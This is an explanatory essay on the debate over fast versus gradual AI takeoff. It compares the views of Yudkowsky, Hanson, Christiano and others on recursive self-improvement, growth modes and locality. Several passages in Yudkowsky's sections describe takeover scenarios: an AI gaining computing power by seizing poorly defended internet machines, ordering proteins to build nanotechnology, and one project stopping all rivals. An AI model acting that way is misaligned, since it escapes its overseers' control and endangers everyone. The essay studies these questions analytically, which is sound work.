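# Fast or gradual AI takeoff: the debate since 2008 and how its predictions have fared

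## What the takeoff debate is about

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from about human-level ability to far beyond it. Since 2008, a fairly small circle of economists, philosophers and AI researchers has argued over what it would look like. Some expect a single self-improving system to overtake everyone else within days or hours, while others expect growth over years, shared among many firms and countries.

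Whether takeoff is fast or gradual affects how people should prepare for it. The blogger Scott Alexander set out the reasons in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). A gradual takeoff would give warning. Researchers could test systems slightly below human level, governments would have time to act, and the outcome would depend on the usual competition among many parties. In a sudden takeoff, most people might still think powerful AI was thirty years off when it arrived. Anyone trying to make it safe would have had to finish the work without testing it on such a system, and whoever owned the first one would control what followed. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, adds in its textbook that current safety work relies heavily on testing systems and fixing what goes wrong, and that a very fast takeoff might allow only one attempt.

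Timelines concern when the takeoff begins, and a person's view on that need not determine their view of how it unfolds. Someone might expect human-level AI in 2060 and a takeoff that lasts a week, while someone else might expect it in 2028 and a takeoff that lasts fifteen years.

### From Good to the present

Much of the debate goes back to a short passage in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this machine "the last invention that man need ever make" and thought it more probable than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century.

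The modern argument began in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated fast takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky called a fast takeoff inside one project "foom". The two debated live in June 2011, and in 2013 Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The book also contains Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which restates his case at length. In February 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued the gradualist side in the essay *Takeoff speeds*. Yudkowsky commented on the essay in a live chat in September 2021, and a long conversation between the two followed. The argument became more quantitative from 2023, when Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published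 a model of what happens as AI takes over more of the work of AI research. Davidson later moved to Forethought, an Oxford research institute, and produced a further estimate in March 2025, which 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes.

### Speed, locality, continuity and cause

Good gave a reason to expect an explosion, but left open how long it would take, whether it would happen in one machine or in thousands, and whether progress would visibly jump. People who say "fast takeoff" often mean to answer several of these questions at once. Christiano's 2018 essay, for instance, contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread much more widely, which combines speed, continuity and the number of projects in a single choice. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* is an attempt to separate progress that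 jumps from progress that is merely very fast. Martin and Eth (2021), in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, went further and treated four questions separately, as parts of a larger model of AI risk.

The speed of a takeoff depends on which start and end points are used. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured from human-level AI to systems vastly more capable than all of humanity. By that measure, a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy starts earlier, with AI that is still below human level but already has a huge impact, because Davidson thought the more important disagreement was about that period. Others measure economic growth. In Christiano's definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first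 doubles within one year. World output currently takes around 25 years to double, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would be very fast by current standards. AI can also do more than people use it for. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish how fast AI's capabilities improve from how fast its impact on the world grows.

The term "slow takeoff" has caused a good deal of confusion. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* complains that readers will take "slow" to mean that powerful AI is further away. A slow takeoff could in fact bring it sooner. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Alexander drew the two kinds of takeoff as curves and observed that the slow one lies above the fast one at every point, because in the slow case weaker AI has already been speeding up research for some time, while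 in the fast case nothing much happens until the leap.

The shape of the growth also matters. Under exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, so a quantity that doubles every two years needs about twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Under hyperbolic growth each doubling is shorter than the last. If one takes twelve months, the next six, the next three and so on, the quantity on paper reaches infinity at twenty-four months. (In equations, exponential growth is dx/dt = kx, and this hyperbolic case is dx/dt = kx².) In one of Bostrom's models, as reported in the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18. Real quantities run into limits first. Thorstad, who doubts that AI will grow in this way, cites a 1960 model in which world population reached infinity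 in 2026. Because of such limits, Martin and Eth define an intelligence explosion as near-vertical progress over a large range, after which progress presumably levels off.

Locality concerns where the gains end up. Growth is local if they stay inside one system or project, and distributed if they spread through trade, copying and competition. Martin and Eth suggest that high fixed costs would keep the number of serious projects small, while AIs that could easily swap code and learned skills would help projects that had fallen behind to catch up. A sudden jump in ability would favour concentration, since one project would presumably get there first. But even in an intelligence explosion, no project would pull ahead if they all accelerated at the same rate, which might happen.

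A discontinuity is a jump well above what the earlier trend predicted, and researchers usually measure it in years of progress at the old rate. If the best score on a test had been rising by four points a year and a new system added forty at once, the jump would be worth ten years. Martin and Eth describe ways this could happen without any self-improvement. The last missing component might make everything else work. For example, a digital copy of a human brain that is 99 per cent finished presumably has far less than 99 per cent of the abilities of the finished one. Or there might be a "hardware overhang", where so many chips already exist when the first human-level system appears that its owner can run a vast number of copies straight away.

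Whether progress looks continuous also depends on which measure is plotted. Alexander's 2022 piece illustrates Yudkowsky's view with a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it rises from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal, and the year it rises from 66 to 200, society is transformed. The growth rate is constant, but people cannot measure the AI's IQ directly and see only the papers and then the upheaval.

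The remaining question is what would cause a takeoff. Good's answer was AI that improves AI, and "intelligence explosion" properly refers to accelerating progress with that cause, whether it happens in one project or many. Martin and Eth distinguish a software route from a hardware route. In the software route, better AI does more AI research, which yields better AI on the same computers. They think this would become explosive if further improvements do not get steeply harder to find, if there is no ceiling just above human intelligence, and if progress depends mainly on thinking rather than on physical processes that can't be sped up. In the hardware route, AI designs better chips, so that more copies of the AI can run and work on the next chips. Total AI capability could then grow explosively even if no individual system became more intelligent. A takeoff could also happen without either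 feedback loop, if a researcher found one crucial insight or investors paid for much larger systems.

### How the answers come apart

An AI takeoff could be fast without any one company getting far ahead of the others. Suppose that forty companies in a dozen countries reach human-level AI within a few weeks of one another. World output doubles in six months, and then again in three, which almost anyone would call fast. But the companies stay close together throughout, because staff change jobs, firms license each other's improvements, and free copies appear a month after every advance.

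Suppose that a developer releases a new system every month, each a third better than the last on an agreed scale. The rate of improvement never changes, so anyone can predict next month's system by extending a straight line on a logarithmic graph. After twenty-four releases, the newest system is about a thousand times better than the one the developer started with. The whole takeoff lasts two years and has no discontinuity. Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than the point next to it, but skiing down would still be unwise.

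People in the debate combine the answers differently. Martin and Eth summarised the public positions, as they understood them in 2021, roughly as follows.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause: does AI improving AI set off an explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Continuity: is there a jump around human level, apart from self-improvement? | Yes | No | No | No |
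| Speed: how does the economy grow afterwards? | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, passing through doublings of about a year | Doubles every few weeks or months | Doubles over years or longer |
| Locality: do many comparable systems exist? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hanson's column is the most likely to surprise a newcomer, because an economy that doubles every few weeks or months would be growing at an unprecedented rate. But growth at a steady new rate is exponential, so it does not meet Martin and Eth's definition of an explosion. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, on Issa Rice's wiki, has a similar table, with a question mark after Hanson's "no". Rice also includes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who has several scenarios in mind. His entry combines an intelligence explosion without a sudden jump and the possibility that one project gets massively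 ahead, so on his view a continuous takeoff could still have a single winner.

### The measures

Arguments about speed and continuity need something to plot, and the same few measures keep coming up.

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Researchers count it in elementary arithmetic operations, and training a leading model takes more than a trillion trillion of them. Algorithmic progress means finding better methods that get the same ability from less compute. The slides on the compute-centric view define "effective compute" as compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. A developer that finds a training method needing half as much calculation for the same result has doubled its effective compute with the same chips.

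Language models begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the resulting base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The loss on each word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next, and the overall loss is the average over all the words. The loss on a word is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 2.30 if the model gave it one tenth. A loss of zero would mean perfect prediction, which is impossible because people do not write predictably enough.

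A scaling law describes how loss falls predictably as compute, data and model size grow. One simple form is L = E + aC^(−b), where L is loss, C is compute and E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. Researchers estimate a and b from smaller training runs. If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the removable part of the loss by about 11 per cent. Developers can use such a law to estimate a large model's loss before paying to train it, but the formula does not predict how much useful ability a given fall in loss will bring.

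Benchmarks measure ability more directly. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, with an agreed method of scoring. It tends to be useful only for a short time, because every model fails at first and a few years later every model gets nearly full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks on a single scale, so it can compare models across a longer period than one benchmark could cover. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an internal version called AECI.

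A model's time horizon measures its ability in hours of human work. The evaluation group METR times skilled people on tasks of different lengths, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may need only a few minutes. Its horizon for a success rate of 80 or 99 per cent would be considerably shorter.

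## Yudkowsky's case for a sudden, local intelligence explosion

Yudkowsky put the claim most plainly in a blog post of 1 December 2008, now a chapter of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He thought a single AI would probably, at some point, improve over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" and end up "way the hell smarter than anything else around". It could then quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. His example was molecular nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules). The AI might start by ordering custom proteins over the internet from laboratories that deliver within seventy-two hours.

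### Optimization power

Yudkowsky's case begins by treating intelligence as a kind of optimization, the ability to hit a small target in a very large space of possibilities. If someone assembles a car's parts at random, the result will almost certainly not drive. A designer who reliably produces working cars is picking out a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, and the smaller the fraction, the greater the designer's optimization power. Planning works the same way, except that the possibilities are futures instead of designs.

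In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". A beaver can build a dam but not a beehive, and the chess computer Deep Blue could only play chess, so neither works across domains. Natural selection does, but it is very inefficient. A mutation that raises fitness by 3 per cent has only a 6 per cent chance of spreading through a population of 100,000, and takes about 768 generations if it does. (The chance is 2s and the number of generations is 2 ln(N)/s, where s is the fitness advantage and N is the population.) A programmer, by contrast, can design something with a hundred interacting parts in an afternoon.

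This definition puts evolution, people and AI on one scale. Yudkowsky thought that people should compare the optimization power going into a process with the designs coming out, instead of extrapolating graphs of economic output over time. But nobody can measure optimization power from the historical record, as he more or less conceded in 2013. Hanson objected from the start that the theory was new and untested, whereas economists had spent decades testing their ideas about innovation.

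Yudkowsky also thought that a few deep insights might separate a weak mind from a strong one. Natural selection only tries designs close to existing ones, but people can understand why a design works, which lets them skip most of the search. Calculus, for instance, made a whole range of physics problems easier at once. He expected the sharpest jump when an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. He suspected that with the right design, a midsize computer cluster of the time could do high-grade thinking much faster than a human.

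### An AI that redesigns itself

Yudkowsky argues that for most of history, the process that did the designing stayed the same while its designs got better. Natural selection produced increasingly sophisticated animals, but the animals rarely changed how natural selection worked. Sex was one exception, because it allowed selection to combine genes from two parents. Later, human brains produced science and technology, but people today have much the same brains as the first farmers. Writing and the scientific method changed how people use their brains, not the brains themselves.

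An AI that could redesign itself would be different. Suppose its programmers ask it for a better method of storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary programming problem, but the AI's own thinking also relies on such a method, so it can install the better one in itself and approach the next problem with an improved memory. Yudkowsky called this recursive self-improvement. He was impatient with people who said humanity had been doing this since it invented farming, because farmers could not redesign their own brains.

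He used a bond to show why the difference matters. A bond that pays $10 a year has returned $30 after three years if its owner spends the interest. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the money compounds, so the equation changes from y = mt to dy/dt = my and growth becomes exponential instead of linear. Human knowledge and technology had already grown roughly exponentially with fixed brains, so he expected something faster once the gains also went into better brains. He did not believe that anyone could predict a real AI by solving such equations, and used them only to explain why he distrusted past trends.

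The same reasoning is behind his view that AI progress need not keep to the pace of human institutions. The 2013 paper applies it to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If human researchers double computing speed every eighteen months, researchers who run on those computers would need only half as long for each doubling as for the one before. Growth would be hyperbolic, reaching infinite speed after thirty-six months. Yudkowsky did not believe the numbers, but he thought they contained an important hint. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and he saw no physical obstacle to a mind that thinks a million times faster. Such a mind would do a year's thinking in thirty-one seconds, so it would be strange if it still took eighteen months to design the next chip.

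An AI would have to wait for experiments and factories, so Yudkowsky expected it to start with its own software and any computers it could rent or steal.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Whether self-improvement takes off depends on how much each improvement helps find the next. Yudkowsky borrowed the term k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor leads to. Suppose an AI's first round of work on itself yields 100 units of improvement, and each unit yields k more in the next round.

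| k | Gains in the first four rounds | Total after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100, 50, 25, 12.5 | just under 200 |
| 1 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 2,000 |
| 1.1 | 100, 110, 121, 133 | about 5,700 |
| 2 | 100, 200, 400, 800 | about 105 million |

When k is 0.5, the total never reaches 200. When k is 1, the AI improves at a steady rate, and when k is above 1, its improvements compound. In practice k would presumably change. It might fall as the easy improvements ran out, or rise because a better AI gets more out of each new idea.

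The length of each round matters as well. In the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, which was slow enough to control because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that arrive late. With the same k and no such delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an investment that pays 0.1 per cent an hour will grow more than 6,000-fold in a year if the payments are reinvested, far more than one that multiplies a hundredfold once a year. An AI might rewrite part of its code in an afternoon, whereas building a chip factory takes years.

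Yudkowsky called the outcome an intelligence fizzle if k stays below 1. He understood Hanson to expect a k slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed this reading. Growth would then speed up but remain gradual, and no single AI would contribute more than a small part of it. Yudkowsky expected k to be well above 1 and the rounds to be short.

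Yudkowsky also argued that an AI was unlikely to improve at a steady pace. Programs that modify themselves have tended to stall. A compiler, which translates code into a form that computers can run, can optimize its own code, but this speeds it up only once. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, revised some of its own rules of thumb, improved a little and then stopped improving. Yudkowsky therefore expected an AI to make almost no progress until it was good enough at improving itself, and then to take off. Steady growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

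This argument is less convincing than it may seem. The world economy has reinvested its output for many decades without stalling or exploding, so k can evidently stay in a narrow range for a long time. Yudkowsky's answer was that the economy has never been able to reinvest in better brains. That is a reason to expect a change, but it doesn't show how large the change will be.

An AI might also cross the threshold by suddenly acquiring more computers. Yudkowsky imagined an AI improving so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then gets 10,000 times as much computing power by taking over poorly defended machines on the internet or finding a profitable way to rent many more. Even if this makes it only ten times faster, the changes would take five years instead of fifty. Each later improvement would also have a larger effect because it runs on the larger system, which might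 be enough to push k above 1.

### Why one system would pull ahead

Yudkowsky's argument for a local takeoff depends on whether improvements spread. Rich countries stay fairly close together economically because knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote the 2013 paper, China's economy was growing faster than Australia's, at about 8 per cent a year compared with about 3, because China could easily adopt what others had already worked out. Human ancestors, by contrast, kept moving further ahead of chimpanzees because none of their useful new genes reached the chimpanzees.

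He expected AI projects to be more like the apes. There would be few serious ones, they would keep their best methods secret, and their systems would be too different to exchange much of what they had learned. If one project then began to improve very quickly, a seven-day lead might let it stop all the others.

Yudkowsky also did not think that many weaker minds could make up for one stronger mind. He argued that four chimpanzees together are not equal to a human. Similarly, a thousand scientists might between them have read every paper in their field, but they would still have to explain the papers to one another in words, while a single mind that had read them all could make the connections directly. He also mentioned Garry Kasparov's victory in a chess match against "The World".

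Yudkowsky also described the opposite case, in which AIs are similar enough to trade improvements freely and most progress comes from their economy as a whole. But he thought that sufficiently large returns would produce a single winner regardless. In a deliberately extreme example, a simple trick leads to superintelligence five seconds after someone finds it, and the runner-up is unlikely to find it in that time.

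### The evidence from human evolution

Nobody could measure k for an AI that did not exist, so Yudkowsky looked at how natural selection had improved brains. He assumed that this blind process had worked in roughly the same way throughout. If better brains had become steeply harder to find, progress should have slowed. But by the 2013 paper's figures, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took only about 1.8 million. He saw no sign that the second step was much smaller. The human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has mostly the same parts, but it has enabled humans to reach the Moon.

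He also drew evidence from the energy that brains use, about a fifth of the body's total in humans. If a mutation makes a brain more efficient but extra thinking is worth little, the brain should shrink and do the same work with less energy. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, much as people sometimes spend more on lighting when it becomes cheaper. Yudkowsky inferred that better brain designs had made additional brain tissue more valuable, and that returns did not diminish sharply at any point up to the human level. Because engineers can plan ahead, unlike evolution, he expected them to make this progress more easily. He wrote that he would be astonished if people took eighty years to build an AI equivalent to *Homo erectus* and then needed another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*.

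He also wrote that the gap between chimpanzees and humans "lightly suggests" that general intelligence has a threshold, where a few final changes turn a mediocre mind into a very powerful one.

Christiano replied in the 2018 essay that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to produce technology. A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on inventing things or building up knowledge. There may well have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at both, but there was little selection pressure for them. AI developers constantly try to make their systems useful and would presumably find such changes early, so an AI somewhat below human level should be much more useful than a chimpanzee. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* restates part of this argument as the claim that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had favoured cultural ability all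 along. Whether that is right depends on whether the simple changes to chimpanzees existed.

The reply is a good argument against a sudden jump in usefulness. It also weakens the claim about returns, though less so, because if selection for these abilities began late, the rapid gains that followed may have been only the easy ones. Yudkowsky accepted that selection on brains had probably intensified among our ancestors, and that the evidence was therefore compatible with steady returns as well as increasing ones.

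Other critics attribute much of the growth in human capabilities to culture. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* points out that what other animals learn during their lives dies with them, and only their genes carry over. Humans teach part of what they know to the next generation. A modest change in the brain that made this possible could have had enormous results over thousands of generations, even if no individual became far more intelligent. This gain would also be possible only once, and an AI that learns from human writing has already benefited from it.

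Yudkowsky considered this argument at length in 2013. He thought chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could copy skills directly from brain to brain, so culture could not be the whole explanation. He also thought humans might have barely crossed the threshold for passing on knowledge, since they do it slowly and lose much of it, while an AI could make thousands of copies of itself with all its skills intact. He admitted that going from no transmission to a little might matter more than all later improvements combined, but he was "extremely skeptical" that every big threshold already lay in the past.

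The Moon landings, then, are poor evidence of how much better a single human brain is than a chimpanzee's. The evolutionary record suggests there was no great barrier just below human level, at least for natural selection. But it gives no value for k and cannot show whether a takeoff would last a week or twenty years.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad argues that research gets harder as it goes on, just as fishing in a pond takes longer once the slow fish near the surface have been caught. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. The semiconductor industry had to increase its research effort about eighteenfold to keep Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than from who is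 working on it. Even a mild decline in research productivity would add up over many rounds of self-improvement.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit but the remaining tenth cannot be sped up, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Exponential growth in computing power has also brought only linear improvement in chess, Go, weather forecasting and several other tasks.

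The best answer is that whether diminishing returns prevent an explosion depends on how quickly they diminish compared with how quickly research effort grows. In Thorstad's own example, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty-one times between 1971 and 2014, at one doubling every two years. Research effort grew eighteenfold, which is only about four doublings, so each doubling of effort went with roughly five doublings of transistor count. If effort had grown in proportion to the power of the chips, progress would have accelerated, even though each researcher was achieving less. Yudkowsky had noted in 2013 that chip power was doubling faster than the investment behind it, and later models of AI research rely on much the same comparison.

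The point about linear improvement depends partly on the scale used. Every 400 points added to a chess player's Elo rating multiply the odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Better software can also make up for less hardware. According to figures in the 2013 paper, the chess program Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue while using about a fifth of the computing power.

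But doubling the speed of chips does not double the amount of useful research, and an AI that has to run long experiments must wait for the results. A ratio from forty-three years of chip-making might also not hold for AI software, or for improvements many orders of magnitude beyond today's. Thorstad is right that anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion needs evidence about the returns to AI research itself, and Yudkowsky had very little in 2008 and 2013.

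### What Yudkowsky later revised

The 2008 definition gave a timescale of weeks or hours. In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky wrote that the time between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence might be "months or years, or days or seconds". This is a much weaker prediction, since several years of self-improvement would also fit what many gradualists expected.

Yudkowsky revised his view more substantially in September 2021, in written comments to the investor Jaan Tallinn. By then most AI progress came from deep learning, in which developers train large neural networks on a great deal of data. Yudkowsky wrote that such AI had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than the picture I argued to Hanson". In 2008 he had said that a few orders of magnitude more computing power would bring a poor algorithm only a linear improvement. Now he allowed that AI might improve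 a great deal before it did anything to improve itself, because developers trained it for longer on more machines. He did not claim to know how fast that improvement would be.

He treated this as separate from his older claim that an AI at a high enough level would improve itself to superintelligence, which he still held "with quite high probability". He thought an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would certainly be enough, and a less capable one might be. He took the surprise of deep learning as a sign that reality could be more extreme than his argument. But if progress comes from buying more computers, other developers can buy them too, which fits less well with one system leaving all the rest behind.

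## Hanson's case for growth spread across the whole economy

Hanson doubted that one AI would leave the rest of the world behind, but he thought the world economy as a whole might start doubling every few weeks or months. An economy that doubles every month is about 4,000 times larger after a year. The economists Moll and Imas are "extremely bullish" on AI, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) they call growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year a reasonable expectation for the next ten to fifteen years. At that rate, output takes fourteen to eighteen years to double.

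In a November 2008 post, now a chapter of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact and would more likely than not arrive within a century. Their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this chance below 1 per cent and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10 per cent.

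### Growth modes

Hanson based his forecast for the economy on a view of history as a series of steady growth rates, or "growth modes", each far faster than the last. He modelled them formally in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised in 2000) and explained the idea to general readers in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a June 2008 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Over roughly two million years of foraging, the human population grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million, doubling about every quarter of a million years. Farming populations doubled about every 900 years. After the industrial revolution, world output came to double about every fifteen years.

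| Mode | Doubling time in IEEE Spectrum | Doubling time in Hanson's formal model | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | 224,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | 909 years | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | 6.3 years | 10 by 2008 |
| Next, if the pattern holds | a week to a month | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | unknown |

Farming grew about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 60 times as fast as farming. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time from fifteen years to between about three weeks and three months. Hanson's "week to a month" is shorter and fits better with his formal model, in which he treated the industrial revolution as still under way and estimated that output would double every 6.3 years once it was complete.

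The model combines an old mode x and a new mode y with the formula (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). When a is 1, the two economies add up. A larger a makes the switch between them sharper, and an a just above 0 makes it very gradual. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. Hanson thought the switch to farming was sharper because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology often improved farming.

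Even a gradual transition could be quick by ordinary standards. Hanson thought that if the next one resembled the industrial revolution, adjusted for the faster growth, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth. It might then grow a million-fold in the following two years.

Only something that affected nearly the whole economy could cause such a jump. Hanson pointed out that even radical nanotechnology would mainly make capital cheaper for manufacturing, which was less than 10 per cent of American output. But about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so machines that could replace human labour would make a huge difference, even if they were no more intelligent than people. He expected the first such machines to be "ems", or emulations, computer copies of particular human brains. Manufacturers could produce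 new workers much faster than people can raise and educate children, and the cost of each worker would fall as fast as the cost of computing.

The growth modes are weak evidence for exact rates and dates. Only two of Hanson's 54 data points came from before 10,000 BC. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had also modelled long-run growth, thought the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might add little to verbal argument. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as foraging or farming, Hanson's formal model would have put the next transition in 1996 or 1976. Growth has also not moved towards a doubling time of 6.3 years; world output currently takes around 25 years to double.

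The model fit the past much better than a single smoothly accelerating curve, with an average error of 1.7 per cent compared with 10 per cent. But it also had more adjustable numbers, which would improve the fit even if the model were wrong. Still, growth has sped up enormously at least twice, and Hanson's case for taking another speed-up seriously does not depend on the precise figures.

### Why the gains would spread

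In principle, a single company could do all the growing, so Hanson needed a separate argument for why the rest of the economy would share in it. He argued that most improvements are small and come mainly from the people who build and use things rather than from research laboratories. A tractor has thousands of parts, and even a spectacular improvement to one of them usually makes the whole tractor only slightly better. The world economy has more parts than anything else people have made, so by his reasoning it should improve most smoothly of all. He noted that world output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and that no single technology affected the figures much.

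Hanson thought the same was true of minds. In 2014, responding to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he described intelligence as average ability across many mental tasks. A system that does well on a wide range of them probably needs thousands of good modules, so there is no single place to improve it. When a software team improves a module, it usually sells access to it. The sales pay for the team's next project, and the customers use the module to improve their own products.

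In another 2008 post, Hanson asked what determines how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. A lead tends to be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, if past success makes future success easier, or if the winner can easily seize something valuable. It tends to be smaller if competitors buy from one another, use the same standards, and can copy leaked information. He thought the first form of life had eliminated every rival, but that success was much more evenly spread in farming and industry, mainly because information leaked more easily.

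Yudkowsky accepted all of these factors and added others, including how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself further. He thought this helped explain why human brains had taken over the world. He also objected to Hanson's choice of cases, explicitly leaving out farming and industry. He thought the relevant precedents were the two successful "world takeovers", by the first replicating molecule and by human beings. The first replicator had no other replicators to trade with. Whether this history supports Hanson or Yudkowsky therefore depends on whether AI projects are more like competing firms or competing species.

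Farming is also only a partly reassuring precedent, because many different peoples adopted it but farmers still displaced most foragers. Information may spread widely among those who can use it while everyone else falls behind.

### The UberTool thought experiment

Hanson opened the 2008 debate by asking readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists considering a company called UberTool. One type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when improving the second. Sometimes tools aid each other in a circle, so that A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. If the circle is short and each tool helps the next a great deal, they may all improve very quickly for a while. Hanson thought these bursts usually ended soon, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

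UberTool believes it has found an exceptionally good set of tools. It plans to spend millions of dollars improving them, then use the improved versions to make further improvements. It may sell a few minor patents, but will keep the important advances for its own developers. It will stop only when its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success.

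UberTool would have to improve its tools much faster than everyone else combined was improving theirs. Suppose it starts with a millionth of world output. To match the rest of the world, it must complete about twenty more doublings than the world does. If it doubled every eighteen months while the world doubled every fifteen years, catching up would take about 33 years. To catch up in four weeks, it would have to double roughly every day and a half. A firm that refuses to sell its best tools also gives up the money and the outside improvements that sales would bring.

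Hanson's real-world example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team understood where computing was going better than almost anyone, and it used its own inventions. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

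Yudkowsky found the comparison between Engelbart's mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He replied that a company would need an innovation on the scale of animal or human brains to have UberTool's prospects, and that farming was too low a standard. He would also have distrusted any UberTool that talked to investors about future cash flows, since people who really believed in such a tool would presumably not do that. Engelbart's failure shows that tools can improve one another without setting off an explosion. But the people using his tools still did the thinking with the same brains, so his failure is weaker evidence about machines that could do the thinking themselves.

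In 2014, Hanson put the UberTool question to Bostrom. He argued that even if better software makes it easier to write better software, a project gains little ground when this helps programmers outside it nearly as much as those inside. In his nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference. He compared imagining that one project would invent superintelligence to hearing in the year 1000 that "industry" was coming and picturing a blacksmith forging it and waving it about in the town square.

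Hanson's argument works best against a small project. In a passage from *The Age of Em* (2016), reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), he describes an AI and a small team whose resources are tiny on a global scale. But a project that could run millions of copies of a capable AI would have its own large community of tool builders and users, and an improvement made by one copy could reach the others almost immediately. Such a project would need many computers, so it would probably depend on outside suppliers and investors, who would share in the gains. Even so, Hanson's reasons for expecting a small team to fail would apply less strongly to it.

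### Tested abstractions and new causes

This disagreement stemmed from another, about how to reason about something that has never happened. Yudkowsky thought the right method depended on the problem. Engineers can calculate the path of a moon rocket before its first launch because they understand each part precisely. People planning an ordinary project can estimate its length better from how long similar projects took than from their own detailed plans. But when the underlying causes change, past cases may no longer be a guide. For those problems he favoured the "Weak Inside View", which means thinking through the new causes and drawing only loose conclusions, such as "things should speed up here".

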